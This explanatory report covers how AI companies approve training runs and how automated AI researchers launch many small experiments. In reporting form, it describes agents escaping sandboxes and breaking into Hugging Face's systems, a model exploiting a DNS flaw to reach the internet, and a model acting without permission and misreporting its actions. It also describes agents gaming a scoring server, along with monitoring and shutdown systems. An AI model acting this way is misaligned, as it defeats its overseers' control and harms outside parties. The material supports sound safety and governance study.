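# Human approval of training runs when AI agents launch thousands of small experiments

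## What is a training run, and what does approving one involve?

A training run is one job that changes the weights of an AI model, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it responds to an input. A run can last from a few minutes on one chip to several months on a whole cluster. AI companies build their models through many runs, and they have treated the start of a very large one as a point where people can approve or reject it, because it is expensive, needs planning, and may produce a more capable model.

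Most runs are far smaller. Companies start them to learn which changes to their training methods are worth keeping, and until recently employees designed and launched them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history, but the company now delegates a growing share of those steps to AI systems. Many of these systems are agents, models that use tools such as a code editor and a job scheduler to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent that proposes, codes, launches and interprets experiments on AI models is called an automated researcher. When automated researchers start thousands of runs, people can't review each one, and it becomes unclear what a human approval covers.

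### Kinds of run

| Kind of run | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | A model with random weights and a very large body of text, code and other data | A model with broad knowledge that can continue almost any text |
| Reinforcement-learning (RL) run | An already trained model, a set of tasks and a way to score attempts at them | The same model, adjusted towards whatever scored well |
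| Fine-tune | An existing model and a smaller, chosen set of examples | A version of the model that fits those examples better |
| Ablation | A training method with one part changed or removed, and an unchanged version for comparison | A measurement of what that part contributes |

Pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and fine-tuning are ways of training a model. The term "ablation" describes a run's purpose, and an ablation can be a short pretraining run, a short RL run or a fine-tune. It mainly produces a number, and the team may delete the weights afterwards. Any run can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and later runs can start from them.

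The kinds of training run overlap in practice. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI set out to list the tasks that make up AI research and development (R&D), much as the O\*NET database does for occupations in the US economy. It considered sorting its sixty-odd tasks by stage of training but decided against it, because many tasks would have appeared under several stages and real training is much messier than one pretraining stage followed by one "post-training" stage.

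### How large is a run?

The usual unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb gives the total for a pretraining run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

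The formula gives 6 × 10⁹ × 1.67 × 10¹¹, or about 10²¹ FLOP, for training a model with 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens. A frontier-scale run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to roughly 400 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens, uses 50,000 times as much compute.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 64 chips finish the small run in about eleven hours. The large run would take the same 64 chips about 62 years, or 20,000 chips about ten weeks. A company can do 500 of the small runs with 1% of the large run's compute.

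The formula needs care outside pretraining. In an RL run, the model also generates its own attempts, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, including tokens in attempts it learns nothing from. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the small pretraining run above, but the resulting model retains the benefit of all its earlier training. The size of a run is therefore a poor guide to the resulting model's capability unless the starting model is also known. Raw FLOP counts also ignore the quality of the training recipe (the code, data mixture, architecture and settings that a company uses for its main models), so some researchers use effective compute, which credits a run for better methods.

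### How small experiments feed a large run

Suppose a team suspects that more mathematics in the training data would make its next model better at programming. Testing this one idea at full scale would take an entire frontier run, so the team instead trains two 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in their data mixture and compares their scores. It may repeat both runs with different random starting weights to see how much the scores vary by chance. The idea passes if the difference between the mixtures is clearly larger than this variation, and many ideas fail this test.

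The team combines the remaining changes into one recipe and trains again, because changes that each help alone may overlap or interfere with each other. It then repeats the comparison at several larger model sizes, since some gains fade as models grow. Finally, the team decides whether to scale the recipe up.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, picks out three decisions along this path from Epoch AI's task list: which experiment to run next, whether to commit a large amount of compute to scaling a project, and what to put into the company's main model. Only the second looks much like approving a large run.

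The small runs mostly contribute information to the large one, such as a better setting, a data filter or a few changed lines of code. The 1-billion-parameter models may never be used again. So the person who approves the large run approves a recipe that hundreds of earlier results have shaped, and takes those results on trust unless somebody reviews them.

### Four human roles

"Approval" tends to blur four roles, which different people may hold, or nobody.

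A person can choose the research direction, such as finding a data mixture that improves programming. This sets the research question but not the number or size of the runs needed to answer it. A person can also authorise a particular run before it starts. Refusing a run at this point loses the least, because the company has not yet used the compute and no new weights exist.

Once a run has started, somebody can watch it. Epoch AI describes this job as catching problems as they emerge and bringing the run back to a healthy course, in both training and evaluation runs. Watching a run is different from watching the agent that launched it, because a loss curve (the record of the model's errors during training) can look normal while the agent trains on data that nobody asked it to use.

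Finally, someone can accept the result. For an ablation, this is the adoption decision, in which the company adds the finding to its main training recipe. For a finished model, it is the decision to use the model or build the next one on top of it.

Pistillo and colleagues instead separate executing work, reviewing it, and making decisions, which they divide into direction-setting and authorisation. Authorisation covers any go/no-go decision whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if it were wrong, such as starting a costly pretraining run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model or weakening oversight over agents. This category combines starting a run with accepting its result, which suits their purpose of telling governments who holds the consequential decisions. It suits small runs less well, because an ablation can be harmless to start and still matter a great deal once its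 finding enters the training recipe.

"Direction-setting" is used in two senses. Pistillo and colleagues define it to include choosing which experiments to run. They also cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and, by Anthropic's account, direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played. In that project a person picked the question and the agents picked the runs, so direction-setting did not include choosing experiments. As Pistillo and colleagues read the public record, people at frontier companies still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

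### Automation levels

Who approves the work is a separate question from how much of it AI does. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5, and other organisations have adopted the scale as "automation levels", AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Epoch AI's label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing a text |
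| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves outputs |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

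In an example of AL3, a researcher decides to test three learning rates (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights) on a small model. An agent writes the training code, starts the three runs and plots the results. The researcher reads the plots and decides what to try next.

At AL4, for example, a researcher might ask whether a different data mixture would improve the programming ability of a 1-billion-parameter model. The agent designs and launches twenty runs, discards two that crashed, adds six more to check a surprising result and writes up a conclusion. The researcher checks in occasionally, narrows the question once and approves the write-up.

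At AL4, a person approves outputs, but Epoch AI's rubric doesn't require a person to authorise any runs. A company can therefore have a human approver on every AL4 project while agents start every run without asking for approval.

Anthropic applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that, by the company's own estimate, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The measurement used internal work records, including Slack messages.

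These numbers deserve some caution, as Epoch AI itself calls its ratings quite subjective. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI R&D as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A company-wide average can also hide the most automated areas. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI may already lead every task in one line of research while people stay marginally involved in most of the company's work.

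The one outside check is by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the review, which makes it harder for others to check.

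### The 2024 red line

*Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a much-cited demand for human approval. One of its red lines forbids any AI system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists held by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

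The signatories did not say what the approval applies to. An automated researcher might run 500 ablations of 10²¹ FLOP each, find a dozen changes that help, and so shape the recipe for its own successor. If approval applies to each run, a person has to approve 500 times. If it applies to the programme of runs, a person approves once at the start and the agent decides the rest. If it applies to the resulting model, all 500 ablations may run unseen, and a person decides when the company is about to train the successor, or perhaps only when the company is about to use it.

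The wording does not decide between these. On a strict reading, the ban on self-improvement would not cover an ablation on a separate small model, because the ablation improves no existing system. The signatories added that the rule includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". That clearly covers the successor, but again not the test models, which are far weaker than the agent that trains them. "Assistance" means more than a signature, but how much more is unclear; a supervisor who corrects an agent's course once a week might qualify.

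The statement also uses the phrase "should be able to", which concerns what a system can do and not only what it does. FAR.AI, a research organisation, read it that way in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, which summarises the statement as a call to prohibit the development of systems that can improve autonomously. On that reading, a company would breach the red line by building an agent that can start improvements on its own, even if the agent had never started one.

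Elsewhere in the statement, the signatories asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, but they gave no figures. Registration would make large runs visible to the state, but it doesn't settle whether the red line applies to runs below the thresholds. IDAIS also called for methods to put the red lines into practice before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them, so the signatories seem to have known that the rule was unfinished.

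Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) took up the question in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They restated the red line to cover a system that improves "itself or other AI systems", which brings experiments on small models much closer to its scope. They also wrote that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear, and none of their four recommendations sets such criteria. One recommendation is that developers detect agents that egregiously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. A company can detect unauthorised runs only if it has decided which runs are authorised. The 2024 red line does not settle whether an ablation is authorised if an agent launches it overnight on a researcher's general instruction to improve the data mixture.

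## How does approval of a single large run work?

When people approve a large run, they are deciding on one job with a budget, a planned start date and a known starting point. Any large run needs a proposal and a forecast before anyone can judge it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about the safety side of this decision than about how they divide up their compute.

### The proposal and the forecast

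The team that wants the run settles on a recipe and a length, then asks for chips. The frontier-scale run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 20,000 chips for about ten weeks, or roughly 35 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $70 million. Those chips can't serve customers or run other experiments in the meantime, so a senior person has to choose between competing uses even if no safety question comes up.

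The team backs its request with results from smaller runs. It trains models of several sizes with the proposed recipe, measures the loss of each (its average error when predicting the next token) and fits a curve:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute in FLOP, E is the loss that would remain however large the run became, and A and α are constants found by the fit. Suppose E is 1.70, and runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP end with losses of 2.50, 2.26 and 2.09. The loss above 1.70 shrinks by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute. The proposed run is 500 times larger than the largest test, or 2.7 more tenfold increases, so the curve predicts a loss of 1.70 + 0.39 × 0.7^2.7, which is about 1.85. The three test runs together use about 0.2% of the large run's compute.

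A forecast like this helps a manager decide whether the run is worth its price. It is much less useful for judging danger, because nobody can tell from a loss of 1.85 whether the model will be able to break into a well-defended server. The danger of an RL run is easier to assess because the run starts from a trained model that people can test first, though they still can't test the model that the run will produce.

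### Safety and security evidence

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a model's capabilities determine which safeguards it needs. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

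Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI put Astra, the model it was then preparing for release, in this class after benchmark tests and expert assessments. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine.

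Reviewers also need evidence of what a model does with such abilities. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure, to see whether they would attack those instead of doing the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after the targets in 56% of the tests that imitated the evaluation's environment, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, without the safeguards it uses in production. It also modelled them on a failure it already knew about, so a clean result is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure.

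### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of leaders from across the company. SAG recommends the level and type of safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, its recommendations can range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, so under the framework SAG can advise against something but cannot block it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

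Anthropic's arrangements have changed more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That version also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which the company kept through version 2.2. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. High-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

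Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, called the new version 3.0 a voluntary framework, and promised more transparency and accountability in its decisions (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has chapters on a safety roadmap, Risk Reports with external review, and governance, but none devoted to approving a training run.

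Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has announced at least one such decision himself. On 30 November 2026 he said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, he stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay.

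### Checks during the run, and the power to stop it

The people who can stop a run in progress are often not the ones who approved it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company applies according to a model's capability and tool use. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute that monitored models use to produce output.

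If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A team that is unsure therefore has to stop, which is a stricter default than in many approval procedures.

A separate system called Control Room carries out the stop. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Control Room can halt further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch.

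### Which documents govern the start of a run?

Most of the published rules concern deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three developers' policies and finds that all of them set conditions for halting development. But the evaluations that would reveal a problem typically happen after the run has started, whether during training, before deployment or after deployment.

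The Preparedness Framework has a similar gap at the start of pretraining. OpenAI's extra requirements apply when a model under development reaches the Critical threshold, and a model with random weights has not reached any threshold. These requirements can constrain an RL run more, because people can test its starting model. On 7 August 2026, before tests had given a firm answer, OpenAI announced stricter controls on Astra's development because it could not yet rule out Critical capability.

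OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, addresses legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it uses legal compute thresholds, but it covers models that OpenAI deploys externally and, in some cases, internally. Two OpenAI documents from late 2026 address points closer to the start of a run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes safety documentation for large RL runs. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

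| Document | Starting or continuing a run | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Safeguards once a model reaches Critical | Safeguards from High upwards |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | Outside its stated scope | External use, and some internal use |
| September 2026 guidelines (OpenAI) | Safety documentation for frontier RL runs | Not covered |
| November 2026 post (OpenAI) | Sandboxing and monitoring throughout research | Review before internal use and again before external use |
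| RSP version 2.2, since replaced (Anthropic) | No training of dangerous models without safeguards | The same rule |

The reviews in the November post take place between stages, but a large RL run starts and finishes within the research stage, so a company could pass every review without anybody approving the run itself. The September guidelines would close this gap for RL but not for pretraining.

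### OpenAI's hold of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

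OpenAI then paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold when it described these measures on 18 August. The company gave two main reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and added that rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent.

To restart, a run had to meet new requirements. Jobs that execute code written by a model needed stronger sandboxes, and OpenAI wanted stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also extended its monitoring and redesigned its networks so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that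 people could not proceed with their workloads until they met the requirements, however long that took.

Smaller runs continued during the hold. To prepare its decision on the large run, OpenAI used them to observe how the model behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. Some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new standard. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to the new environments, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI says all this was very costly and delayed its frontier research.

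OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. Its posts of 18 August and 1 September did not include who approved the restart or what threshold the evidence of alignment had to meet. Outsiders can see that OpenAI set conditions and considers them met, but they can't check that judgement.

On 1 September, four days after the restart, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. These would have restarted first if size had decided the order, but the requirements applied to a job's environment, such as its sandbox, network and monitoring, and an unsafe environment is a problem for a small job too. OpenAI did not explain the order. A plausible reason is that a single very large run justifies weeks of engineering on its own environment, while small experiments have to wait.

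Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the hold a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said more researchers would have left without the hold.

On 20 September, a research model training in the new environment exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. Monitoring during the run caught a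 breach that the security work before the earlier restart had failed to prevent.

### Safety cases for training

Eight days after the breach, OpenAI proposed a more formal kind of approval, modeled on the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to decisions about developing a system as well as deploying it, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

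A safety case for training is harder to make than one for a finished aircraft, because the model changes throughout the run and the argument has to hold for every version the run might produce. The case would need to state how far the model's abilities can grow before someone has to rewrite the case.

OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Press accounts, including The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, describe three things the documentation should establish.

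- **Training does not reward bad behaviour.** People and agents review the training data and repair tasks that a model could cheat on. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets levels at which this blocks the run. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that earns a score for its reasoning may learn to hide things from monitors.
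- **The model cannot get out.** The team attacks its own sandboxes and infrastructure using checkpoints from frontier runs, and closes the gaps it finds. It stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **People would notice and stop it.** Monitoring should catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

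A safety case is weaker if its safeguards can fail together. Suppose testing, sandboxing and monitoring each fail in 5% of dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.05³ of those situations, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that in 1% of those situations the model can recognise tests and behave well only during them, break out of its sandbox, and mislead the monitor. All three safeguards then fail in about 1 in 100 situations, some 80 times as often. A safety case that doesn't examine the weaknesses its safeguards share can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

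*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure that is part of OpenAI's answer to this problem. After the training team has written its case, another team member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

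The board's Safety and Security Committee, or a similar internal body, should be able to read the case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. The company should also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument. The senior leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The same article says the company should also be able to look beyond the single run and trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for instance to generate data or grade other models, and remove the effects if necessary.

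OpenAI had begun to implement the guidelines when it published them. They are considerably stronger than the Preparedness Framework's arrangement, in which an advisory group makes recommendations that leadership can reject. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought that full implementation would be a large improvement, but objected that managers at one level hold all the vetoes. He would give vetoes to the board and technical staff too. He also doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

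By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases among its new processes and cut its frontier training off from the live internet. But it described the oversight of its decisions more loosely than in September, saying that its determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, so some decisions could be made without SAG's review. The containment argument was also still changing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists what the company's red-teaming agents (models told to attack its defences) had found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Such findings improve a safety case, but they also show that it can quickly go out of date.

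### Does a gate suit large runs?

Approving large runs in advance is practical partly because a company starts only a few, so senior people have time for each one. The review also costs little compared with the run. A thousand hours of staff time at $150 an hour costs $150,000, or about 0.2% of the $70 million in the example above. Large runs also have a planned start, so a company can postpone them, as Anthropic did when it moved its pretraining from November to January.

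A large run is also hard to start quietly, because it needs thousands of chips and the work of many people in research, engineering and security, any of whom may object. This protection depends on which staff remain. By mid-August, OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and two others who had led safety or alignment teams, Axios reported. Giving the head of safety a veto offers little protection if that person is new to the job or reluctant to use it.

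The evidence available at approval is a weaker point, since the model does not exist yet. In September, OpenAI withheld its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi quotes *Wall Street Journal* reporting in which OpenAI's new head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described both problems. OpenAI caught them before release, but only after it had paid for the training, because the tests could only be run on the trained model.

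By the time an approver sees the request, the company has also committed much of the money. It has reserved the chips, and the 20,000 in the example above cost almost $1 million a day whether or not the run has started. Other jobs can use some of that capacity, which reduces the loss from a delay. The company can easily calculate that loss, but nobody can put a comparable figure on the accident that a delay prevents. Competition adds to the pressure to approve. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt it competitively, and it has called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind, according to Business Standard.

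OpenAI's hold in August shows that these pressures don't always decide the outcome. It is less reassuring about routine approvals, because OpenAI imposed it after its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence about routine approvals, since by Amodei's account no incident came first.

In all these cases the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it is somewhat removed from the team that wants the run, but it is still part of the organisation. Anthropic's current policy includes external review, but this applies to the company's Risk Reports, and a reviewer of a periodic report has less power over a particular run than someone who must sign off before it starts.

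Reviewers who approve only large training runs also never separately review improvements that don't need one. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs".

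## What do AI agents run, and how many runs do they start?

Many of the runs that no senior reviewer sees are ablations and other short experiments. In several public projects, agents have started hundreds or thousands of these experiments after a person set the goal. AI companies describe similar work in their own research clusters, but they mostly report agent hours, which can't be converted into a number of training runs.

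### An experiment loop, step by step

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch* (2026), a small version of the loop that runs on a single chip. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and scores the model, and it never changes. The second contains the model and its training code, which the agent edits. The third is a page of plain written instructions, which only the person edits.

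1. The person writes the instructions, points a coding agent such as Claude or Codex at them, and leaves.
2. The agent edits the training file. It may change the architecture, the batch size, the optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights) or anything else in the file.
3. A training run starts and stops after exactly five minutes, not counting startup.
4. The scoring code tests the new model on text that it did not train on.
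5. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the edit. Then it returns to step 2.

The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. According to Garry's List, it saves its successful edits as a series of versions of the training file, so the person can see in the morning what changed and in what order.

The score is bits per byte, a form of the loss that measures how many bits the model would need, on average, to encode each byte of the test text:

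bits per byte = total loss on the text ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The more usual measure, average loss per token, depends on how much text each token covers, so changing the vocabulary can shift it without improving the model. Bits per byte avoids this. The fixed running time also helps with comparisons, because a small, fast model and a large, slow one both get five minutes. The drawback is that the agent finds whatever learns fastest in five minutes on that particular chip, which may not be what learns best over ten weeks.

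Karpathy advises users to disable all permissions before the agent begins, so it doesn't stop to ask before each action. The person chooses the direction and can read the log afterwards, but doesn't authorise individual runs. Edits are kept or discarded overnight based on the score.

A five-minute run takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP if the chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, as in the earlier examples. A night of these runs uses only about an eightieth of the compute of the single 1-billion-parameter run described at the start.

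### What 700 experiments found

Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on nanochat, his small open project for training a chat model. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, so it kept about 3% of what it tried. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that this model had 24 layers, up from 12, and that the gains accumulated when the agent combined the changes.

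On the larger model, the "time to GPT-2" fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this as the time eight H100 chips take to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 evaluations.

Some kept changes may be luck, since scores vary by chance. If none of the agent's edits had any effect, the first would still beat the starting score half the time, the second would beat both earlier scores a third of the time, and so on. Over the course of 700 edits, chance alone would produce an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about 6, new records. An agent that keeps 20 changes has probably found some real improvement, but a few of the 20 could be worthless. The test on the larger model is better evidence, though it shows only that the changes help when combined, not that each one does.

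A shorter session had the same weakness. In a report on GitHub, an agent working for Karpathy described an overnight improvement from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* gives the number of experiments as 126. One reader asked whether so many experiments would eventually make results on the test text unreliable, since the agent picks whatever happens to do well on it. Another quoted Karpathy as saying that two earlier findings, one of them a particular random seed, had not held up.

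Karpathy's second round cut the time further, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He explained on Hacker News that he had changed the instructions to direct the agent, in a single line of text, to another project, modded-nanogpt, for ideas. The agent found new pieces of architecture as well as better settings, and some of them helped.

### Nine agents on a research problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a demonstration by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on the less routine question of whether a weak model can train a stronger one. The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the weak model stands in for those people. The weak model, or teacher, had 0.5 billion parameters, and the stronger model, or student, had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would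 prefer.

The "gap" is the difference between the weak teacher's accuracy and the accuracy that the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. The score is the share of that gap which the student recovers when it has only the teacher to learn from:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In the study, two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 of it in five more days, after 800 cumulative hours of work that cost about $18,000. In a hypothetical case where the teacher gets 60% of cases right and the ceiling is 80%, those scores correspond to student accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

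In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each agent had its own sandbox. The agents shared findings on a forum, passed code to one another and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, but still reached almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse. Without one, they tested an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

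The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents, which started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, worked far more hours in total and could submit unlimited predictions. Some agents abused the unlimited submissions. One loop tried many random seeds, kept the model with the luckiest seed and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified entries that relied on cheating, but Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks.

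The best method carried over fairly well to new tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls that method the agents' most effective, but the technical write-up identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. If the write-up is right, the trial did not test the 0.97 method. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, so the failure may be due more to how they ran the trial than to the idea.

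A later attempt at larger scale went better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had looked for ways to correct alignment failures in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used just over 2,000 training examples. A fine-tune of that size takes very little compute, but it substantially changed the behaviour of a frontier-scale model.

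### Making training code faster

Anthropic also repeats a narrower test with each model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

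Anthropic sets the goal and the checks in advance, so the model never has to decide what is worth training or whether the result matters. The starting code also leaves a lot of room for improvement. An agent would probably gain much less on a company's main training code, because engineers have usually worked on it for years. Whether such gains speed up AI progress overall depends on how they combine and what else limits progress.

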